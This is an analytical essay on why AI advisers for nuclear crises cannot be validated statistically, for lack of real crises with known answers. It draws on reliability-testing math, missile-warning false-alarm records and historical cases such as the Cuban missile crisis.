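# Validating AI Advisers for Nuclear Crises Without Real Crises to Test Them On

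## The problem: advice on nuclear war cannot be checked against nuclear wars

AI advisers for nuclear crises are software systems that assess a situation or recommend a course of action to a human, who makes the decision. They have no authority to launch a weapon. A nuclear crisis is a confrontation involving at least one nuclear-armed state in which nuclear use is a real possibility. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the crises that came near it are few and disputed. Evaluators therefore have very little to check an adviser's recommendations against.

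This problem predates AI advisers. In the 1960s an Air Force general distrusted the advice on nuclear war planning given by Alain Enthoven, the civilian head of the Pentagon's Office of Systems Analysis. Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable?*, quotes Enthoven's reply: "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." This is a strong answer to a claim of superior experience, but it only removes a reason to prefer the general's judgment to the analyst's, and gives no reason to trust either. People defending AI advisers, or one kind of AI over another, can make the same argument, since the rival advisers have fought no nuclear wars either. How much the argument helps them depends on what it takes to test an adviser.

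### Where an adviser could sit

Software could advise at four points in nuclear decision-making. It could support warning by sorting sensor signals into missile launches and everything else, and support assessment by estimating what an adversary is doing and why. It could also draft options for leaders to compare, or recommend one of them. US doctrine instead lists five functions: force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). Warning and assessment fall under situation monitoring, and drafting options falls under planning. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of the decision, but language models may still shape the assessments and options that reach the decision-makers (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026, *The Nuclear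 Decision-Making Benchmark*).

Accounts differ on how much AI nuclear systems already contain. The Federation of American Scientists (2025) reported that participants in expert workshops saw AI as already part of nuclear command systems, mainly in early warning and signals processing. Shanahan (2025) saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into those systems or into its formal decision procedures. Some of this disagreement is probably about what counts as AI. Nuclear operations have used automation and AI in some form for decades, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025).

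Newer AI tools may well reach nuclear decisions indirectly, through non-nuclear uses. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) describes nuclear uses as a lower priority at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. But intelligence analysis can matter a good deal in a crisis. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a case from that spring, during the war with Iran. A report that circulated across the US military falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military made plans to act. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model to generate the report, and US forces had quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force, according to *AI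 Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026). Special Operations Command does not run the nuclear forces, yet the model's output reached people who were preparing to act against a nuclear-armed state.

Three kinds of system could fill these roles. A rule-based system follows explicit rules or weights that people write. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) uses the term "first wave" AI for programs that apply experts' if-then rules, such as those that run airline autopilots and automate nuclear power plants. A classifier is a trained model that sorts inputs into categories, such as "missile launch" or "no launch". In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing a classifier for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to work out whether it is likely to be a missile (Agahi, 2026, *Before the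 Warning Becomes a Crisis*). A generative system produces open-ended text or other content, such as a situation report, a list of options or a recommendation with reasons. In practice it is usually a large language model, like the one behind the report on the Chinese ship.

### What validation requires

Suppose a hospital wants software to flag tumours on chest X-rays, and the specification calls for a flag on any shadow wider than six millimetres. Verification means showing that the program meets this specification, whether or not the specification is right. Validation means showing that the program does its real job, finding the patients who have cancer, well enough under the conditions in which doctors will use it. A program can follow the six-millimetre rule perfectly and still do this job badly, because some tumours are smaller and some shadows are scars.

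To validate the program, the hospital needs ground truth, meaning correct answers known independently of the program. Biopsies provide these. If the hospital has a thousand old X-rays, a hundred of them from patients whose biopsies found cancer, and the program flags 90 of those hundred and 45 of the other nine hundred, then it catches 90 per cent of the cancers and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the healthy patients. Doctors may disagree about whether that is good enough, but they can base their arguments on measured error rates.

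Engineers can verify a nuclear adviser in much the same way, given a specification. Validation is harder because no archive of nuclear crises provides confirmed answers, as biopsy results do in medicine. The missing answers also vary with the adviser's role. If an adviser reports a missile launch, waiting half an hour will usually show whether it was right. It is much harder to establish whether an adversary means to attack. Horowitz and colleagues observe that the adversary's leaders may not have decided, and that a state preparing a first strike can look much like one readying its forces because it expects to be struck. Nobody may ever find out whether a recommendation was right, since leaders follow one course and never see where the others would have led.

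### The CSIS debate

The gap came up directly on 24 January 2025, in a public debate at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to the CSIS transcript, *PONI Live Debate* (2025), the motion was that the United States should increase its reliance on AI to enhance decision-making in its nuclear command, control and communications systems. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, spoke for the motion. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a co-author of the 2019 paper on nuclear stability, spoke against it. Neither wanted a machine to decide on a launch, according to Breaking Defense's press account, *ChatNC3*.

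Scharre began with the claim that AI systems adapt terribly to situations outside their training data. "What is the training data set that we would use for nuclear war?" Scharre asked, and answered that, thankfully, there isn't one. A real crisis would therefore be unlike what an AI adviser had learned from, a mismatch that engineers call distribution shift. The adviser might work well in peacetime, win its users' trust, and then fail when they needed it most. The claim that AI systems adapt terribly was strong in early 2025 and looks too strong now. The worry doesn't depend on that claim, though, because even if a model could adapt to a crisis unlike anything in its training, nobody could show beforehand that it would.

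Mineiro's central argument was that a missile fired from another continent leaves roughly 25 to 30 minutes for a response, and that leaders would have more of those minutes to think if software processed sensor data, identified objects and worked out flight paths more quickly. In rebuttal, Mineiro granted that there was a real lack of "lived training data" for nuclear use, hoped it would stay that way, and held to the point about speed. Scharre called buying time an admirable goal but doubted that a recommendation of uncertain reliability would achieve it, since leaders would have one more thing to be unsure about. That seems right. Saving minutes helps little if leaders must spend them wondering whether the program has gone wrong, so Mineiro's argument also depends on validation.

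Scharre and Mineiro ended up closer to agreement than the motion suggests. Scharre accepted using computer vision to identify mobile missile launchers but rejected a system that would predict a surprise attack, because data exist only for the first task. Mineiro wanted AI mainly to recognise patterns in very large volumes of data, and found generative uses in nuclear command less compelling.

In June 2026, Singer wrote of training data for fighting nuclear wars that "there is none" (*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*). Singer gives this as one of several reasons governments will not hand nuclear decisions to machines, and adds that no political leader would blindly follow an AI's advice against their own judgment. If that prediction holds, an AI adviser would have limited influence at the moment of decision. But leaders may still accept assessments without knowing that a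 model helped produce them.

### Data to train on and cases to test with

Scharre's question and Singer's statement both concern training data. Discussions of nuclear AI often confuse a shortage of training data with a shortage of cases to test a system on. A rule-based system, for example, needs no training data because people write its rules, but its users still need cases that show whether the rules are any good.

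Large language models have absorbed a great deal of writing about nuclear strategy, but nobody has a set of correct answers to check their advice against. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) notes that the models have absorbed the classic works on deterrence by Thomas Schelling, Herman Kahn and others. Panda and Reddie think this literature dwells too much on threats and too little on ways out of a conflict. Jensen and colleagues, at CSIS and the company Scale AI, put 151 expert-written nuclear-policy scenarios to eight language models, in many variants and five times each, and collected about 380,000 responses. They could measure how often the models chose a nuclear threat and how often they changed their answers, but they could not mark any answer right or wrong, and more training text would not have helped.

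Simulated crises could supply as much training material as developers want, but they may not make up for the lack of real crises to test an adviser on. A high score in a simulation shows only that the adviser agrees with the people who designed the simulation.

Elsewhere in the debate, Scharre discussed testing through a comparison to driving. Companies develop self-driving cars on the same roads where the cars will later operate, and everybody agrees that fewer accidents are better. Similarly, an automated landing system does the same thing in peacetime as it will do in war. Nuclear crises provide no equivalent setting for testing, and Scharre doubted that anyone could tolerate the accidents that would happen while a system learned in real use.

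### The argument in five premises

Once the worry concerns testing, it no longer seems tied to systems that learn from data. It grows into a more general argument:

1. Relying on an AI adviser in a nuclear crisis requires validating it.
2. Validating it requires representative cases with known answers.
3. Nuclear crises supply almost no such cases.
4. Substitutes, such as near-misses from history and simulated crises, do not fill the gap.
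5. All this holds for every kind of AI, whether rule-based system, classifier or generative system.

Therefore the gap is no reason to single out generative systems.

None of the writers discussed so far states this argument whole. Its premises have different owners, some of whom would reject the conclusion.

Both sides of the CSIS debate accept something like the first premise. Scharre demanded a level of assurance fit for a task with zero tolerance for failure, and Mineiro wanted pre-launch data processing to be vetted as robustly as possible. A milder view expressed at the FAS workshops was that AI outputs raise less concern when humans can validate them without time pressure than when they are meant to support a rapid decision. But this kind of validation checks one output at a time, and people who have time to do it are relying on the adviser less.

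Scharre's closing remark that machines do well where there are lots of data and clear measures of better performance comes closest to stating the second premise. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, gives the reason for including the word "representative" in that premise: the difference between peacetime data and crisis data is a key obstacle to making sure that AI is safe for nuclear decisions. Jensen and colleagues recommend ways to study models when no correct answer exists, such as repeating a question and shuffling the options. But they do not offer this as validation, and they say their results are not evidence that any model is suited to the job.

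The third premise has the most support but also a serious critic. Panda and Reddie call it the "0-n problem", meaning that there are no wars between nuclear states to observe. Messmer says only that little nuclear crisis data exists. Michaels tells the Enthoven story but rejects the framing behind it, because the nuclear option arises only inside a war or an international crisis, and many of those have had a nuclear side, from the Berlin blockade to Ukraine. Michaels names thirteen wars, crises and groups of crises and says the list is incomplete. The criticism is aimed at people who write nuclear war scenarios and doesn't mention AI, but it also applies to testing AI advisers. Nuclear crises have happened even though nuclear wars have not, so the premise can be only that there are almost no cases to check advice against, and it needs a further argument that the crises lack known right answers.

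Shanahan holds that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command enterprise in a real crisis, and he calls exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient. Kenneth Payne of King's College London takes a more hopeful view in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), noting that language models can play thousands of simulated crises and so produce data that would otherwise take decades of historical observation. But he describes those scenarios as deliberately artificial and does not present them as a test of an adviser's fitness.

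Horowitz and colleagues come closest to stating the fifth premise explicitly. They argue that a decision aid can be no better than the data behind it, whether people wrote its rules or it learned from examples, and that no real data show what reliably signals an imminent pre-emptive nuclear attack. A program that learns from examples therefore has none to learn from, and analysts who write rules may not know the true indicators. This is a strong point about predicting a surprise attack. It does not show that AI faces the same problem in recognising a missile in flight, since launches outside any crisis provide signatures to compare. Horowitz and colleagues were also not writing about chatbots that draft options.

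Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion applies only to the gap itself. Shanahan singles out large language models as too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions, and those objections would stand even if history had provided a thousand well-documented crises. The fifth premise must also mean that the gap affects every kind of AI equally, since a shared gap may still affect some kinds much more than others. If the effect is equal, the argument supports distrusting rule-based systems and classifiers as much as it supports worrying less about generative ones. Enthoven's reply had the same limitation, because it put the analyst on equal terms with the general without showing that either knew how to fight a nuclear war.

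## How much a handful of cases can prove

Validating an adviser takes representative cases with known answers, and nuclear crises supply almost none. It would take far more than the five or ten cases that history might provide, because even an adviser with a perfect record over twenty crises could still fail, on average, in one crisis out of seven.

### What a perfect record rules out

Suppose that an adviser has a fixed chance p of giving seriously wrong advice in any one crisis, and that a failure in one crisis makes a failure in the next no more or less likely. Its chance of getting through one crisis without failing is 1 − p, and its chance of getting through n crises is (1 − p)^n. An evaluator who has seen n crises and no failures can work out how large p could be before such a clean run became surprising. By the usual convention, a result is surprising if it had less than a 5 per cent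 chance of happening. The upper limit on the failure rate is therefore the value of p that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists rely on it when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. For a trial of 300 patients, they put the upper limit on the risk at 3/300, or 1 per cent.

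If an adviser handles twenty crises without a mistake, the exact upper limit on its failure rate is 13.9 per cent. With one mistake in the twenty, the limit rises to about 22 per cent. Michaels's incomplete list of wars and crises with a nuclear side has thirteen entries, and an adviser that handled all thirteen correctly could still have a failure rate of up to 21 per cent. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, an evaluator would need about 3,000 crises without a failure.

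Even a system that leaders would seldom consult may need a failure rate lower than 1 in 1,000. If they expect to use it in thirteen crises and want less than a 1 per cent chance that it fails in any of them, the failure rate has to be below about 1 in 1,300. Showing that would take some 3,900 trials without a failure.

These figures favor the adviser because they assume that somebody notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. Bad advice in a nuclear crisis may do no visible harm if the adversary backs down anyway or an official quietly ignores the advice, which would then be counted as a success.

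The figures also assume that the developers did not build the adviser around the test cases. Anderson, Stewart and colleagues (2023), in *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation*, describe this problem in software that looks for signs of secret weapons programmes, where cases are also few. Developers normally hold back a random sample of their data for a final test. When the events of interest are rare, developers can hardly form a representative sample, and if they keep testing on the same one, information about it leaks into the design and inflates the scores. If developers adjusted an adviser until it passed all twenty crises, the 14 per cent limit would no longer apply.

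### Telling a good adviser from a worse one

Leaders may not need an adviser's exact failure rate. They may only want to know which of two advisers is better. Suppose that one gives the right advice in 90 per cent of crises and the other in 70 per cent, a very large difference. The evaluator wants a test that would wrongly report a difference between equally good advisers only 5 per cent of the time, and that has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the real one. The standard formula for the number of crises each adviser must face is

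n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² ÷ (0.9 − 0.7)²

Here 0.8 is the average of the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5 per cent and 80 per cent requirements. The formula gives about 62 crises each. With twenty each, the test would detect the difference only a little over a third of the time.

Evaluators could use fewer cases by giving both advisers the same crises. In the most favourable situation, where the weaker adviser fails wherever the stronger one does and in some other crises too, about 37 crises would be enough to tell a 90 per cent adviser from a 70 per cent one. But real competitors are likely to be closer than that. Telling a 90 per cent adviser from an 85 per cent one takes nearly 700 crises for each adviser, and somebody has to know the right answer to every crisis.

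### Many false alarms and no attacks

Missile warning has the best records of any task an AI adviser might take on. After two false alerts in one week in 1980, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two of its members to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes three levels of response. Duty officers at four command posts first held a missile display conference to judge the data. If the commander of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would bring in the president.

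In 1979 there were 1,544 routine display conferences and another 78 about possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. No missile attack conference had ever taken place, but four events in those eighteen months reached the level of a threat assessment. Their causes ranged from a decaying rocket body to a faulty computer chip.

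*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, gives NORAD's figures for a longer period. Conferences about possible threats rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983 and totaled 999 over the seven years. Only six events went on to a threat assessment conference. Marsh attributes the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference, so the rise does not show that the system was getting worse.

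The false-alarm rate depends heavily on what counts as an alarm. Marsh counted only alarms that reached a threat assessment, which gives slightly less than one a year. Earlier researchers had counted every conference about a possible threat, which gives about 143 a year. "False" also needs defining, because one of the four threat assessments in Hart and Goldwater's report concerned real Soviet missiles, fired in a training exercise. But once evaluators settle on a definition, they can calculate a rate, because there have been thousands of occasions in peacetime when the right answer was "no attack".

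They cannot do the same for the detection rate, the share of real attacks that the system would report. There have been no attacks, so n is zero, and (1 − p)^0 equals 1 whatever the value of p. The record therefore cannot rule out any rate of missed attacks. Test launches give engineers some evidence about the sensors, but a real attack would test the whole system, including its crews. In June 1980 the crews recognised the false data within minutes, though Hart and Goldwater noted "an air of confusion" afterwards. The senators wondered whether the same crews could have handled a real attack that arrived after stray data of this kind, which a count of false alarms cannot show.

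This imbalance in the data could also mislead anyone who tunes a warning system on its record. Hart and Goldwater describe a continuing struggle to keep the system sensitive enough to miss no launch without overwhelming its users with irrelevant signals. Marsh points out that lowering the chance of one kind of error raises the chance of the other. This holds for a given set of sensors, but better sensors can reduce both kinds of error. The peacetime record contains no attacks, so a program that never raised an alert would score perfectly on it. Developers who adjusted a classifier to do well on that record would see every false alarm they removed, but would not see that they had also made the classifier more likely to miss an attack.

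### What an alert is worth

Even a very accurate warning system will produce mostly false alerts if attacks are rare enough. Suppose a system gives one verdict, attack or no attack, for each screening period, and the chance of an attack in any period is 1 in 100,000. Suppose it detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of the periods without one. Ten million periods would contain about 100 attacks. The system would detect about 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so about 1 per cent of its alerts would be real.

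In a calm period, then, officers are right to doubt an alert from a system that is 99.9 per cent reliable when nothing is happening. If a crisis raises the odds of an attack to 1 in 100 and the error rates stay the same, about 91 per cent of alerts are real. But the error rates may also change. If the false-alarm rate rises to 5 per cent because forces are moving and sensors are picking up unusual activity, only about 17 per cent of alerts are real.

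All these numbers are invented. Evaluators could measure the peacetime false-alarm rate, but they have no record from which to estimate the detection rate or the odds of an attack during a crisis, and very little from which to estimate the false-alarm rate in one. Whether officers should believe an alert during a crisis depends on all three.

### From peacetime to crisis

Distribution shift between peacetime and a crisis can make even a long record weak evidence of how an adviser will perform in a crisis. If an adviser has handled 3,000 cases without a failure, its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000 by the rule of three, but only for cases of the same mix. If just three of the 3,000 came from crises, the evidence about crises is three successes, which are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63 per cent.

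US warning procedures show how the same fault can matter more in a crisis than in peacetime. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks…"*, draw on the nuclear-command specialist Bruce Blair, according to whom NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and needed positive signs from only two of the three to report an attack with high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence might already point to an attack, so a false alarm from one kind of sensor could be enough to trigger such a report. NORAD was also prepared to treat an unexplained sensor outage during a crisis as a sign of attack, in case saboteurs had caused it. Peacetime counts of false alarms and outages therefore cannot show how often such faults would have been taken as evidence of an attack in a crisis.

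To model accidental war, Barrett and colleagues needed the probability that leaders would launch missiles in response to a mistaken warning that had reached the highest level. They had one case from a calm period, a Norwegian research rocket that set off a Russian alert in 1995, and none from a crisis. For crises, they therefore treated every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This represents ignorance honestly, but it means that the model's results for crises rest on an assumption instead of data.

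The software may also behave differently when conditions change. Anderson and colleagues report tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory on a model that classifies signals from pictures of their frequencies over time. When the noise level in the test rose fivefold, the model's score fell from 84 per cent to 25 per cent. A version designed to resist noise did better, but its score still fell from 88 per cent to 41 per cent. The researchers knew what would change and could measure the effect, but evaluators preparing for a nuclear crisis would have to guess what would change and by how much.

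Anderson and colleagues recommend monitoring a model after its release, since the data it receives may come to differ from its training data. This is sensible for software in daily use, but for a nuclear adviser the important differences might appear only once a crisis begins. Monitoring would then reveal the problem when leaders were already relying on the system.

Scharre worries that a good peacetime record would win users' trust. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine and stop checking it. Breaking Defense notes that this bias has contributed to fatal accidents in war, in commercial aviation and on the roads. If officers check an adviser less carefully after a thousand correct routine assessments, they will be less likely to catch its errors in a crisis, where the software is least tested.

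Peacetime testing is still useful. An adviser that fails on ordinary days is unfit, so testing can remove many bad candidates before a crisis, though it remains uncertain whether those that pass are fit.

### Advice that nobody takes

An adviser's record can include only the advice leaders followed, because they never see where a rejected recommendation would have led. Suppose an adviser makes recommendations in twenty crises, leaders follow twelve of them, and all twelve of those crises end peacefully. The adviser's supporters can claim twelve successes out of twelve, which would put the upper limit on its failure rate at 22 per cent. But the leaders presumably rejected the eight recommendations that looked most dangerous to them, so the twelve are weak evidence of what would happen if leaders came to trust the adviser more. The selection could also be unfair to the adviser, since some of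 the eight may have been better than what the leaders did.

Even the twelve apparent successes are weak evidence of good advice, because nuclear crises have so far ended without nuclear use under all sorts of leaders and advice. If a good adviser leaves a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war in each crisis and a bad one leaves a 5 per cent chance, the chance of no war over thirteen crises is 88 per cent with the good adviser and 51 per cent with the bad one. A clean record would thus be only about 1.7 times as likely with the good adviser, although the bad one is five times as dangerous.

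Telling these two advisers apart by outcomes alone, at the same standard as before, would take about 285 crises with each. Around fourteen of the crises with the worse adviser would end in nuclear war. Medical researchers handle a similar problem by assigning treatments at random and comparing large groups of patients. Governments could not and should not run such a trial on nuclear crises.

### Why testing alone runs out

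Engineers faced the same statistical problem decades ago with software for aircraft and industrial plants. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a program that may fail with a probability of no more than one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. They first treated the program as a black box, which means that testers feed it inputs and check its outputs without looking inside. If each input has a probability p of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same expression used to derive the rule of three. At the maximum permitted failure rate, testers would expect to wait more than 1.1 million years for a single failure if they ran one copy of the program, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

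Fixing faults during testing does not make the method work. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures from tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, and testers then spend longer and longer looking for rare ones. Both papers concern ordinary software, so the difficulty does not depend on machine learning.

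Butler and Finelli allow an exception for programs that receive inputs very rarely, because testers can run through those inputs much faster than they would arrive in real use. If a program gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls from over a million years to 16 days. An adviser that leaders consult only in crises would be this kind of program, but testers would need about 14 million test crises to fill those 16 days. Butler and Finelli add that testers must also determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than running the program. Littlewood and Strigini require the test cases to be statistically representative of real use. The main obstacle to testing a nuclear adviser is therefore the lack of representative crises with known answers, rather than time, which is the main obstacle for aircraft software.

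Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their argument after twenty years and found its basic message still valid. Faster computers by then let testers simulate far more operation, so the length of testing mattered less. More of the doubt concerned the test harness, which is the software that runs the tests, and the test oracle, which is whatever supplies the right answers. Testers of nuclear advice have no oracle for the most important questions.

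Another possible approach is to combine several systems and act only when they agree. If each of two systems fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Marsh applied similar reasoning to missile warning. Assuming that false alarms occurred once a year and independently of one another, Marsh calculated that false alarms of a land-based missile attack from two kinds of sensor would overlap long enough to trigger a launch no more than about once in 19,000 years.

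Butler and Finelli show how much such results depend on assuming that failures are independent. Joint failures might be a thousand times more frequent than calculated, and testers could still run the systems for a century without seeing one. Butler and Finelli also describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested each of 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Asking several AI advisers and following the majority has the same problem, because advisers that learned from similar texts may well make the same mistakes.

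Besides test results, people consider who built a system, what methods they used, and how similar systems have performed. Littlewood and Strigini treat this other evidence as a Bayesian prior belief, which test results then update. An observer who begins with no relevant knowledge and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000. Strong prior evidence can justify more confidence. But to conclude from the same 1,000-hour test that the program has an even chance of lasting a million hours, an observer must have almost believed that before the test. The conclusion then rests almost entirely on the prior, and Littlewood and Strigini insist that the prior needs a scientific foundation.

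Littlewood and Strigini doubt that the usual sources of confidence in new software, such as a developer's past successes, are enough. If a method of building software has succeeded in n projects out of n, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five successes give 6/7, or about 86 per cent, but only if the new project resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are, even when comparing an automatic landing system with an electronic flight-control system. An adviser for hurricanes or financial panics and one for nuclear crises surely differ more than those two systems do.

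Mathematical proof is another source of evidence, but a proof applies to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, which may not match reality. It can help verify that the program meets its specification, but it doesn't establish that the specification is right. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that several kinds of evidence together justify more confidence than any one of them, but they expected the gain to be modest, and several orders of magnitude too small for the most demanding uses.

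In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the limit on confidence depends on the system, the evidence available and what engineers know about systems of that type, rejecting the common reading that they had proposed a fixed ceiling for every system. A nuclear adviser with a narrow job might therefore warrant more confidence than one with a broad job. Where the evidence falls short of the requirement, Littlewood and Strigini saw three honest options: users can decline to deploy the system, deploy it while admitting that their confidence is limited, or accept a lower standard of safety. They regarded the last option as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which technical evidence should not be stretched to justify.

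## What past crises and near-misses can and cannot show

Michaels argues that the many wars and crises with a nuclear side hold a great deal of relevant experience. If this is right, the third premise, that they supply almost no usable test cases, is doubtful. Leaders in these crises issued nuclear threats and drew up nuclear plans, and many left memoirs or gave interviews. Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state for most of the 1960s, recalled that the nuclear option occasionally appeared on lists of possible actions in Vietnam, but that three administrations fought with conventional weapons and eventually lost. A former Soviet general recalled that Moscow's political leaders never considered a pre-emptive strike, even over Cuba in 1962.

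Evaluators can learn a good deal from such testimony about what leaders do. Some predictions about behaviour can be checked against the historical record. For example, an adviser that predicted in 1968 that Washington would use nuclear weapons in Vietnam before accepting defeat would have been wrong. Most recommendations can't be checked this way, because the rejected alternatives were never tried. Few people would dispute that nuclear restraint in Vietnam was the right choice, so asking an adviser about it would expose only a very bad one.

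Michaels also assumes that nuclear use would require a conscious decision by a state's leaders, which is probably true of most paths to nuclear war. But leaders could make that decision because of a false alarm, and a submarine commander out of contact with home might make it without them. Testimony about what leaders intended is poor evidence about either danger.

### Counting the crises

The number of cases depends on how a nuclear crisis is defined. The International Crisis Behavior project, an academic database, lists around 500 crises since the end of the First World War. It includes any situation in which a state's leaders saw a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a higher chance of fighting. Many of these had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig counted only the crises on this list between nuclear-armed states, and found 20. His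 definition excludes some of the thirteen entries on Michaels's list, such as the First Gulf War, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann collected more than 200 military threats that states with and without nuclear weapons made between 1918 and 2001 to force concessions. In a later book, they examined about twenty cases of nuclear coercion.

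Lists of near-misses use different criteria from lists of crises. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the London think tank Chatham House, found at least 13 cases of near-use since 1962, according to the University of Bristol's *Report reveals 13 'disturbing' nuclear near-misses*. A near-miss list can include a false alarm that happened outside any crisis between states, but it would leave out a long confrontation in which nobody came near using a nuclear weapon. Evaluators cannot just add the lists together, because they measure different things and some events appear on several of them.

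The number of cases can also grow without any new crises. Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) analyses 52 "dyads", counting each pair of opposing states twice, once from each side. If three nuclear-armed allies confront one nuclear-armed adversary, that one crisis yields three pairs and six dyads. The same events shaped all six, so they are not independent tests.

Kroenig found that states with larger nuclear arsenals than their opponents were more likely to win crises. In Duck of Minerva's *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that the superior and inferior sides had prevailed at similar rates in the 20 crises he studied. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev re-analysed his data in *Survivability Not Superiority* and found that an arsenal's ability to survive an attack mattered more than its size. They warned against drawing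 strong conclusions even from this finding, because the sample was small and the results depended on the choice of statistical model. If an adviser recommended standing firm because its side had more warheads, Kroenig's analysis would support the advice, but the other two would offer little support.

The historian Francis Gavin doubted that such data could settle the matter. His *What We Do, and Why it Matters* (2014) responds to a joint defence of statistical methods by Fuhrmann, Kroenig and Sechser, and opens with a reminder from the political scientist Robert Jervis of how little anyone knows about the influence of nuclear weapons. Gavin favours close study of the documents from a few confrontations. A label such as "won" or "lost" summarises a historical judgement that newly opened archives may overturn. The political scientists can reply that a historian who knows one crisis thoroughly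 cannot tell from it whether the crisis was typical. Neither method establishes what advice leaders should have received, which an evaluator needs to know.

The cases may be too different to treat as one sample. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) points out that scholars treat nuclear crises as events with a common logic but disagree about what that logic is. If Kroenig's 20 crises fell into four types of five crises each, an adviser with a perfect record on one type could still have a failure rate of up to 45 per cent on crises of that type.

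### Cuba and Petrov as test items

To turn an event into a test item, an evaluator must establish what decision-makers knew at the time, what advice an adviser could have given them, and which advice was right. The Cuban missile crisis ought to be a good candidate because historians have studied it more closely than any other nuclear crisis. In October 1962 American aerial photographs revealed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy's advisers debated an air strike, an invasion, a naval blockade and a diplomatic bargain. Kennedy chose the blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles after he promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey.

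The 1962 blockade of Cuba created one of the worst dangers of the missile crisis, even though it looks like the right choice in hindsight, so evaluators can't simply treat it as the correct answer. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016) describes four Soviet submarines that arrived in the same week as the blockade, with authority to launch a nuclear attack without orders from Moscow. American warships enforcing the blockade hunted them, and Kennedy's advisers did not know that they carried nuclear torpedoes. If evaluators mark an AI adviser's advice by what historians know now, they penalise it for missing information that nobody in Washington had. If they mark it by what Washington knew in 1962, they have to judge the quality of the reasoning, and the peaceful ending no longer determines the mark. In either case, they don't know how an air strike would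 have ended.

Perhaps an AI adviser could be asked to estimate the risk of war instead of recommending an action. In a 1986 interview that Michaels cites, Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen recalled the president putting the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis "somewhere between one in three, and even". Sorensen himself thought the risk impossible to quantify. He said that on one night of the crisis Kennedy's advisers would probably have called the odds of war better than even, and that at other times he would have put them well below a third.

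The peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 does little to show which estimate of the risk of war was right. Peace had a 67 per cent chance if the risk was one in three, and a 99 per cent chance if it was one in a hundred. The outcome therefore favours the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.5, which is too little to rule out an AI adviser that gave either one.

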